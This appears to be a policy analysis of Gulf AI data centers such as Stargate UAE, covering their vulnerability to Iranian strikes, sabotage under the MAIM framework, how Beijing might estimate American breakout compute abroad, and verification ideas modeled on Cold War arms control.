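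On November 30 he told CNN that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet" and that attacks on American data centers would cause a crisis worse than the one in 1929. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* points out that he named no sites and did not claim that Iran had ordered an attack. Earlier that month, President Trump had called a return to war "highly unlikely."

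The economic threat is exaggerated, at least in terms of physical damage. All the working data centers in the Middle East together have only about as much power as one site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Investors could still panic, but the physical loss would be a small part of what American AI companies own.

### How is the UAE changing its plans?

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. The original design put all 5 GW on a single 10-square-mile campus. In September 2026, four of the six people who spoke to Reuters expected a network of data centers across the country instead. The first phase of Stargate UAE would go ahead on its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

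The redesign includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. It probably also includes blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials are considering putting some buildings underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, have mountains. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan or what it would cost.

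G42 answered that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review." This could be consistent with what the sources said, because the changes mostly affect the 4 GW that nobody has started to build.

Concrete protects a data center's chips better than its cooling equipment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. Chillers have to release heat into the open air, so builders can't seal them in a bunker, although keeping spare chillers some distance away would help.

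Interceptors would stop many drones but probably not all. If each drone has the same independent chance of getting through, the calculation is simple:

chance that at least one drone gets through = 1 − (share intercepted)^(number of drones)

If defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, the chance that at least one of 20 drones gets through is 88 percent. If they have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, it falls to 18 percent. An attacker can raise it again by sending more drones, which are usually cheaper than the missiles that shoot them down.

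Spreading the campus out means no single attack can disable all of it, but each new site needs its own interceptors. Dispersal would also hinder a large training run much more than it would hinder serving customers.

### Would it help to build underground?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground can take three to five times as long. They expect the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively hard. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise a finished bunker. A rival could also sabotage it during the years of construction, or threaten something else the owner values.

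An underground version of Stargate UAE's first phase would have taken about five to eight years instead of 19 months, by the paper's multiple for underground construction. A buried site begun now would therefore open between 2031 and 2034, after many people in the industry expect the AI race to be decided.

The multiple is a rough judgment, and the paper gives no worked example. It also applies to the world's largest supercomputer and an enemy with the best missiles, while the Emirati plan is more modest. A small vault for military data is much easier to build than a buried gigawatt data center, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge when they compare large underground sites with small ones. A few meters of earth and concrete could also stop a Shahed drone, even if that would not stop a heavy ballistic missile.

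Better protection could weaken deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify large data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, because even a rumor of fortification could make a rival fear a breakout. The UAE has reason to protect its sites from Iran, but China might still wonder what an American laboratory planned to do in a data center built inside a mountain. Defenses that stop only drones should worry China less, because its missiles would still get through.

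### Does a foreign location lower the attacker's risk?

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) that runs from spying on a rival's AI project to wider war. The table's last column is a judgment about Gulf sites and isn't taken from the paper.

| Rung | Examples in the paper | Is the attacker's risk lower abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Slightly, for agents at the site |
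| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often | Somewhat, if the job needs an insider |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, deleting code | Somewhat |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants | Probably much lower, unless the host has a firm American guarantee |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to other assets | Hardly |

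Most espionage has little to do with where the chips are. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, whose engineers are mainly in the United States. An agent at the Abu Dhabi site would have to avoid the Emirati police, whose Falcon Eye surveillance system can access thousands of cameras, according to CSIS. But if the police caught a Chinese agent, the UAE might prefer a quiet expulsion to a public trial, since China is its largest trading partner.

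Covert sabotage is easy to mistake for ordinary faults. At the fault rate Meta recorded in 2024, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day, so a few more might go unnoticed. Hackers can cause such faults from anywhere, but an insider who damaged the cooling pumps would be safer in Abu Dhabi than in the United States, because American police could not make an arrest there without the UAE's help.

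The effects of an open cyberattack would differ mainly in who else suffers. Shutting down a power plant in Texas could cut power to American homes and would put strong pressure on the United States to retaliate. A similar attack in Abu Dhabi could cut power to Emirati homes instead, so the attacker would run less risk of American retaliation but would start a dispute with a second government.

Location matters most for a physical attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard such an attack as "likely unnecessary" because cyberattacks should usually be enough. Abu Dhabi is a few hundred kilometers from Iran, while no Iranian drone or missile can reach Texas from Iranian soil. China has missiles that can reach Texas, but American commanders might mistake a launch for the start of a nuclear war. A conventional missile aimed at the Gulf would be less likely to cause that mistake.

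Distance doesn't make American sites completely safe. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases thousands of kilometers from the front, using drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks and launched close to the bases. Someone could try the same near a data center in Texas, where the usual fences and guards would do little to stop drones. But the operation took Ukraine about a year and a half to prepare, while Iran could launch drones at Gulf sites from its own territory.

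### Would the United States respond less strongly?

The United States has some precedent for responding less forcefully to an attack abroad. In 2019, drone strikes disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but Washington blamed Iran and responded with sanctions and more troops rather than airstrikes. An American president would find it very hard to show the same restraint after a missile attack on Indiana.

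A rival could also have another country attack a data center in the Gulf. Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026) relays a report in the Guardian that China or Russia might unofficially help Iran carry out such attacks. In a race toward superintelligence, China could give Iran the coordinates of the important buildings and let it decide when to strike. This hypothetical plan would be much harder to arrange against a site in the United States, which has no hostile neighbor firing missiles at it.

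The host government is another weak point, because a rival can frighten it without attacking. According to Global Times, Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, argues that Rezaei's threats are also aimed at Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, to make them urge Washington not to attack Iran again. A rival could use similar threats to press a host to refuse consent to a breakout.

However, a strike abroad also makes an enemy of the host country. The UAE, for example, bombed Iran in return. China would also risk its oil supplies and its trade with the Gulf. OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate Stargate UAE, and American troops are stationed nearby, so a strike could easily kill Americans, and few presidents could then treat it as only an attack on foreign property.

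Iran's attacks are weak evidence about how Washington would react in peacetime. American aircraft were already bombing Iran, so it had little extra punishment to fear for hitting Amazon's data centers. Iran also wasn't trying to stop a breakout. The buildings held general cloud services, and Iran probably gained most of what it wanted from the publicity. A rival that wanted to stop a frontier AI project would have to find the right building and destroy enough of it, and might start a war by doing so. The attacks do show that American ownership will not protect a data center from a state that is already under attack, even in countries that host American forces.

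### What has the United States promised to defend?

America's written promises to defend the host states vary widely, and Norway has the strongest. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, an armed attack on Norway counts as an attack on every member, although each member decides what action to take. The planned site at Narvik is only about 600 kilometers from Murmansk, where Russia has large forces, so its security depends more on that promise than on distance.

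No Gulf state has a comparable treaty. Bahrain signed a security agreement with the United States in 2023 under which the two governments would consult and plan a response to an attack. President Trump went further for Qatar in a 2025 executive order that treats an armed attack on the country as a threat to the United States, but a later president could revoke the order. Saudi Arabia signed a defense agreement with Washington in November 2025 whose text is not public. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner, a status that brings closer military cooperation but does not oblige the United States to defend it.

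Bahrain's agreement and the American naval headquarters there did not keep Iran from attacking. They may have influenced how Washington fought the war, but nobody can separate their influence from that of Washington's other reasons for fighting.

Saudi Arabia has also sought protection elsewhere, signing a defense pact in August 2026 with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and Turkey, a NATO member. Vedomosti reports that the pact provides for a collective response to aggression against any of the three. An attacker would therefore have to consider how Pakistan and Turkey might respond before hitting one of Humain's data centers. The pact did not deter the Houthis, however. In October they struck Riyadh's international airport repeatedly, killing 12 people in one attack, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026).

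None of these promises mentions the data centers that American companies are building in phases, and a blackout caused by hackers might not count as an armed attack under any of them. CSIS expects American computing in the Gulf to tie Washington to the region as oil once did, which would make Washington more willing to defend the sites. But CSIS made that forecast before the war, and even then it noted that official American strategy was giving the Middle East a lower priority.

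A laboratory can reduce the danger by using its Abu Dhabi data center only to serve customers, because a rival that bombed it would then risk a war without stopping the breakout. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want rivals to spare data centers that merely run consumer services, but a rival would need inspections or good spies to know which ones those are. A rival might still attack such a site as a warning, because destroying it would show that the rival was serious without hitting American soil. The paper's ladder has one rung for all physical strikes, but Washington and Beijing would probably see a large difference between a strike in Abu Dhabi and one in Texas. If they disagreed about how large the difference was, Washington could mistake a strike that Beijing meant as a last warning for the first attack of a war.

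## How do data centers abroad affect a rival's estimate of American breakout potential?

An analyst in Beijing could find every large American-backed data center in the Gulf and estimate its power use fairly well. Learning who controls the chips and what they are being used for would be harder. Even the best spies could not be sure whether the host state would let the United States use the chips in a crisis. This uncertainty hardly matters while the capacity abroad is small. If it grew to several gigawatts, the capacity in doubt could equal almost half of American domestic capacity.

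### How much compute is there?

Large data centers are easy to find because there are few of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide with more than 10 MW of power. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate misses some sites in China and some that companies run for their own use, but an intelligence agency could still regularly photograph all of them, including the campus in Abu Dhabi.

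Small sites are much harder to identify. The same review cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and from the outside their power use looks like that of a hospital or a large supermarket. One such site is far too small for a frontier training run, but Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that sites below 100 MW could together provide significant compute.

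A government could also try to hide a large cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a military might not need the public grid. Companies looking for customers and investors have little reason to hide their clusters in the Gulf.

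After finding a site, the analyst estimates how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers do this from outside, using satellite images and any permits and company disclosures. They estimate the electrical power of the computing equipment, partly from the size of the cooling system, and then use models to convert power into compute.

A rival that estimates a data center's compute from its power can be badly wrong. In Epoch AI's ranking, Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana but more compute, equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s compared with 818,000. Colossus 2 gets about 50 percent more compute from each megawatt because the two sites use different chips.

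The chips in a building can also change. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the Nebraska site's compute will rise from the equivalent of 199,000 H100s to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, while its power rises only from 237 to 395 MW. Much of the increase in compute would come from replacing old chips inside existing buildings. An analyst who watched only the roof and the cooling equipment would miss most of the increase.

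A rival would probably find its estimate harder to check in the Gulf than in the United States, where researchers can compare images with public permits and regulatory filings. China can partly make up for this with its own satellites. Epoch AI had to judge the Abu Dhabi site from a year-old image, but a Chinese agency could take a new one whenever it wanted.

Trade records could also help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data to track the main components of AI data centers. Outsiders could once get a useful number from American export licenses, but the main companies bringing chips into the UAE no longer need individual licenses, so there may be no such number for later shipments.

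China can also get information from its own manufacturers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers' documents could reveal hidden sites. Chinese companies such as Innolight make many of the optical transceivers that connect AI chips. Their sales records would give Beijing a rough idea of how much equipment American companies were buying worldwide, though perhaps not where it ended up.

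Company announcements are the easiest evidence to get and the most misleading. An analyst who relied on them would count 5 GW in Abu Dhabi, where Epoch AI still listed no working capacity in late November 2026.

### Whose is it, and what is it doing?

Epoch AI can estimate the power of the Omaha site to the megawatt, but it labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the site's user "speculative". 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that even with a perfect analysis of a data center, researchers may still be "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use."

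The problem is worse abroad, where the owner and operator often come from different countries and, as Richardson and colleagues found, the operator is often undisclosed. But the partners in Stargate UAE have announced that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. An analyst who assigned its chips to the UAE because they are there, or to G42 because it probably owns them, would underestimate the American total.

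Satellites can help show whether a site is running. SatVu sells thermal satellite images, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations often reveals a new data center's startup days or weeks before any public announcement. It also claims that the images can show when only one part of a supposedly working campus is drawing power. Even if SatVu is exaggerating, an intelligence agency with similar images would probably know within weeks that the first phase in Abu Dhabi had opened.

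An analyst can't tell from heat whether a chip is training a model or answering customers, but might be able to tell from a detailed record of power use. Chips in a large training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while customer demand varies with the time of day. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that a state could steal data from the grid or use devices to measure power use. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that without espionage, power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. Operators also have commercial reasons to smooth out swings in power, and Nvidia's GB300 racks store energy for that purpose.

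Research agents would be even harder to recognize. They mostly run inference, as customers' agents do, so a site that switched from selling software services to improving OpenAI's next model might look almost the same from outside. Intercepted network traffic can reveal patterns typical of large training runs, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, but when a run uses a single cluster, nearly all of that traffic stays inside the building.

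The remaining sources are human, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors. An agent in Abu Dhabi could describe a data center's racks and guards, but an engineer at the laboratory's headquarters would be more likely to know which jobs the data center runs and why. Delaney expects that American security will probably be too weak to keep China from following technical developments inside American AI projects.

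Delaney also suggests that people who favor mutual sabotage to restrain the race should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security, because rivals would then see less and might turn from cyberattacks to missiles. A laboratory in the Gulf faces this dilemma because the measures that would best protect its model weights would also make it harder for Beijing to confirm that the site was only serving customers.

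### Could the United States redirect the chips in a crisis?

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which somebody knows, from mysteries, which nobody knows yet. The number of chips in Abu Dhabi is a secret, but whether the UAE would allow a breakout is a mystery because its leaders have not had to decide.

Some of the evidence is in contracts. A rival that obtained the agreement between G42 and OpenAI might learn how quickly OpenAI could remove other users, whether it may train models on the site, and whether G42 could object. The rival would learn less from American law, because export controls let Washington forbid a use of the site but not order one.

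Past behavior is an uncertain guide to what a host would decide in a breakout. When American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, Britain let some of them take off from its bases, while France and Spain refused to let them fly over, though all three were NATO members. The UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran in 2026, but Iran had attacked Emirati territory. In a breakout, the UAE would risk conflict with China for a technology it might not control.

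### An illustrative range

A simple calculation shows when these unknowns matter:

usable capacity = capacity at home + (capacity abroad × share that can be reassigned × probability that the host consents)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the United States has 10 GW at home, and the analyst knows only that the reassignable share and the probability of consent are each between 0.2 and 1. The last column shows how long a job would take if it needed 12 months on the 10 GW at home alone and its speed rose in proportion to the number of chips.

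| Capacity abroad | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Time for the 12-month job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 GW | 10.01 GW | 10.2 GW | 11.8 to 12 months |
| 1 GW | 10.04 GW | 11 GW | 10.9 to 12 months |
| 5 GW | 10.2 GW | 15 GW | 8 to 11.8 months |

With 0.2 GW abroad, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase, the uncertainty is trivial, smaller than the error the analyst would make by misjudging capacity at home by 2 percent. With 5 GW abroad, the highest estimate is almost 50 percent larger than the lowest.

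The effect on breakout time is probably smaller than the table suggests. In Gan's economic model, the pace of research grows only with the square root of compute, so an extra 5 GW would cut breakout time from 12 months to about 9.8, rather than to 8. A rival would still lose more than two months in which to notice the breakout and respond.

The formula also gives an average, which may not be a possible outcome. If 60 percent of the 5 GW could be reassigned and the host had a 50 percent chance of consenting, the result would be 11.5 GW. But the United States would have 13 GW if the host consented and 10 GW if it refused. A cautious planner in Beijing would probably prepare for 13 GW.

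The chance that a host consents depends on what the laboratory wants to do. A host that would hesitate to let it train a superintelligence might let it serve more customers, because that looks like ordinary business. The probability of consent for that use might be close to 1, and the laboratory might not need to ask. Serving customers from abroad could free chips at home for the breakout, so an analyst who counted only the chips that could train the new model would underestimate what the foreign sites contribute.

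### What if the estimate is wrong?

An estimate that is too high could lead to a needless preventive attack. In a simplified model, Beijing attacks if

probability that waiting leads to defeat × cost of defeat > cost of attacking

If defeat would be ten times as bad for China as the consequences of attacking, Beijing attacks once it puts the probability of defeat above 10 percent. An analyst who reported 15 GW when the usable total was 10.2 GW might raise Beijing's estimate above that threshold. If Beijing expected striking the Gulf to do China little harm, the threshold would be lower and a mistaken attack more likely. Destroying the sites abroad would remove only 0.2 GW of usable capacity and leave the 10 GW in the United States.

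Governments rarely calculate so neatly, but bad estimates have contributed to wars. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded five months later and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The Bush administration had other reasons for war, so a better estimate might not have prevented it.

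A milder result of overestimation is an arms buildup. In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs helped show in 1961 that it had very few launchers, but the United States went on to build more than a thousand missiles of its own. China could likewise respond to an inflated count of American data centers by building more of its own, which seems more likely than an attack.

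The United States could also provoke an attack without coming close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers one outcome in which an American project outpaces China but never produces a superintelligence, and Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Chips in the Gulf could increase Beijing's alarm even if they contributed little to the project.

A rival that underestimates American breakout potential risks being surprised. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. If China underestimated American compute, it might not discover a breakout until quiet sabotage would be too slow to stop it, and then have to choose between launching missiles and accepting defeat.

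Delaney gives another reason China might be surprised. Influential people there seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. An analyst who shared that view could count every chip in Abu Dhabi correctly and still classify the site as commercial.

Beijing could overestimate a campus's capacity in the early years, because announcements make it look larger than it is. It could later underestimate the same campus if new chips are installed in the old buildings.

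### Do foreign sites make the total harder to see?

If the UAE split the remaining 4 GW of its campus into eight 500 MW sites, each would still be far too large to miss. But the analyst would no longer know whether the sites could work together on large jobs, since the cables between them would be underground.

Washington faces the same problem in counting how much computing Chinese companies rent. Its November 2026 rule adds up computing across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, according to National Law Review. The customer records the rule calls for would also interest Chinese intelligence, since they could contain information that satellites can't collect.

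Mixed ownership complicates a rival's estimate more than dispersal does. A cluster might have an Emirati owner, two American operators and customers from a dozen countries, and the rival's analysts would have to decide how much of it to count as American. The answer could change suddenly if G42 sold a majority of its shares or OpenAI rented more space.

A host with ties to both powers can also make a site easier to observe. Many Chinese companies do business in the Gulf, and their staff meet the officials and contractors who know about power supplies and construction schedules. The host might volunteer information to calm Beijing. Malaysia is already planning more disclosure for its own reasons. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

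A host like the UAE may also restrain how the chips are used. The UAE has an interest in telling China that it would never allow a breakout from its territory, and China might partly believe it because the UAE has so much trade to lose. But the UAE would have the same reason to say this even if it had privately promised Washington the opposite. A contract clause barring large training runs would be better evidence for Beijing than an assurance.

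Foreign sites probably widen the range of a rival's estimate more than they narrow it. A well-connected host makes it easier to learn how many chips there are, but the chip count was never the hardest part of the estimate. The rival must also judge whether the host would consent to a breakout, an uncertainty that doesn't arise at American sites. With 5 GW abroad, that uncertainty can matter more than any error in counting chips.

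### Did the SALT negotiators solve a similar problem?

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about which weapons abroad to count. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, Moscow wanted to include every weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This would have covered several hundred American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, but not the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which couldn't reach the United States. Washington refused, arguing that the aircraft were there to defend its allies against those missiles and that the talks should be about intercontinental weapons.

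The two sides settled the dispute mostly by leaving the aircraft out. Their interim agreement of 1972 covered only long-range missiles and allowed the Soviet Union about 2,360 launchers to America's 1,710. Moscow could see the difference as partial compensation for the aircraft, although Washington had its own reasons for accepting it, including a lead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. At Vladivostok in 1974, Leonid Brezhnev dropped the demand to count the aircraft and agreed to equal limits. SALT II, signed in 1979, also left the aircraft out. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments largely observed it until 1986.

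Today China could take the position Moscow took and ask to count all the compute an American laboratory can use, wherever that compute is located. Washington could reply, as it did then, that the sites abroad serve another purpose, in this case business. A deal might leave those sites out of the count and give China a higher limit in return.

That would be riskier for data centers than it was for aircraft. By 1974 each side had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few hundred aircraft could not decide a war. An AI race could be much closer, and a few extra gigawatts might matter. A limit that covered only compute in the United States would also encourage companies to build in the Gulf, where a chip can do the same work. SALT II prohibited each side from getting around its limits through other countries, and an AI agreement would need a similar but much more detailed clause.

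The comparison also fails on ownership and purpose. The American armed forces owned and commanded the aircraft, although an ally could deny them the use of its bases. In Abu Dhabi, the United States would depend on two American companies, an Emirati one and the Emirati government. The purpose of a nuclear-capable bomber was also obvious, whereas the same rack of chips can be used to write advertisements and, a few hours later, to improve a model.

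Location also matters less for chips than it did for the aircraft, which worried Moscow because they were close to Soviet territory. Chips in Abu Dhabi are no more useful against China than chips in Texas, so Beijing has no special reason to want them moved. It would mainly want to know how many there are and who can use them.

### Declarations, inspections and chip counts

The simplest remedy would be for states to declare their large data centers. Inspectors could compare the declarations with satellite images, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear sites, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Sites abroad make this harder because each government could omit a data center on the grounds that it belongs to the other. To prevent this, the host could declare every site on its territory, and the United States could declare every site its companies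 operate. Any site on only one list would need an explanation.

Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep the records and verify AI companies' promises about how they use compute. Oracle, for example, could report how much of the Abu Dhabi cluster OpenAI was using. China would probably not trust an American company's report, so inspectors would need a way to check it.

| Measure | What Beijing would learn | Main difficulty abroad |
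|---|---|---|
| Declarations by host and operator | The location, power, owner and main users of each site | Two governments have to agree on what counts |
| Chip counts | The number and type of chips | The host must admit inspectors again whenever the operator replaces many racks |
| Cameras inside the site | Whether anyone is adding or moving chips | Both powers and the host must trust the cameras |
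| Checks on computing jobs | Whether the site is training a new model | Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers several of these measures. Security cameras are already standard in data centers, and inspectors could check that a building has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. The paper concedes that inspectors would struggle to find a well-guarded site that a state had hidden somewhere unusual, such as underwater. This limitation matters more for finding a secret project than for measuring commercial campuses in the Gulf.

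The hardest part would be letting a rival's inspectors near American models. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using AI inspectors, which would examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the data center was creating a destabilizing model. The paper calls this speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspector's own code. The paper also suggests that the threat of sabotage could push rivals to accept inspections, since a state that proved a site was harmless would be less likely to have it sabotaged.

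Host countries have agreed to inspections of American bases before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let Soviet inspectors visit American missile bases in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and the five countries gave their consent in a separate agreement with the United States. The UAE could likewise agree to admit Chinese or neutral inspectors, and it might be more willing than most hosts because it wants to stay on good terms with both the United States and China.

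Inspections would help least with the fourth question, because nobody can inspect a decision that Emirati leaders have not made. But if the UAE promised to bar training runs above a certain size and let inspectors verify compliance, Beijing could lower its estimate of the share that an American laboratory could reassign. The estimate would fall only part of the way, because a laboratory could still free chips at home by serving its customers from Abu Dhabi.

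### What have Washington and Beijing said?

The new US-China dialogue on AI has not publicly addressed data centers abroad. The two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a few days later they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

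In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said they also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel might help in a crisis over the Gulf, for example if an accident at an American laboratory looked like sabotage. But Bessent didn't mention chip counts, inspections or foreign sites.

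Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The guardrails could in principle cover data centers abroad, but there is no sign yet that they will.

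According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, Trump threatened at the same press conference to impose "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. He did not explain how he would enforce it and said he had not yet told his own officials. If he imposed the tax, American capacity abroad might never reach the 5 GW at which the estimate becomes so uncertain.

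A Chinese analyst would be unwise to assume that he will. Four months earlier, his administration had made it easier for eight American companies to send chips to the UAE. A tax on American builders might also not apply to Stargate UAE, because an Emirati company is building it.

Chinese statements from the same weeks were about other subjects. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The state newspaper Global Times has covered Iran's threats to Gulf data centers,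 but mainly as a matter of investment and regional politics.

None of these statements treats the Gulf data centers as American breakout capacity. This omission is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks, because China's military would not publish its estimates and its diplomats have little reason to offend Gulf governments. It could also mean that Chinese officials see the sites as Emirati and Saudi projects, or as too small to worry about yet. Trump seems more worried about losing the chips than about frightening Beijing. He told reporters that he would keep data centers out of other countries "because China will take all of them."
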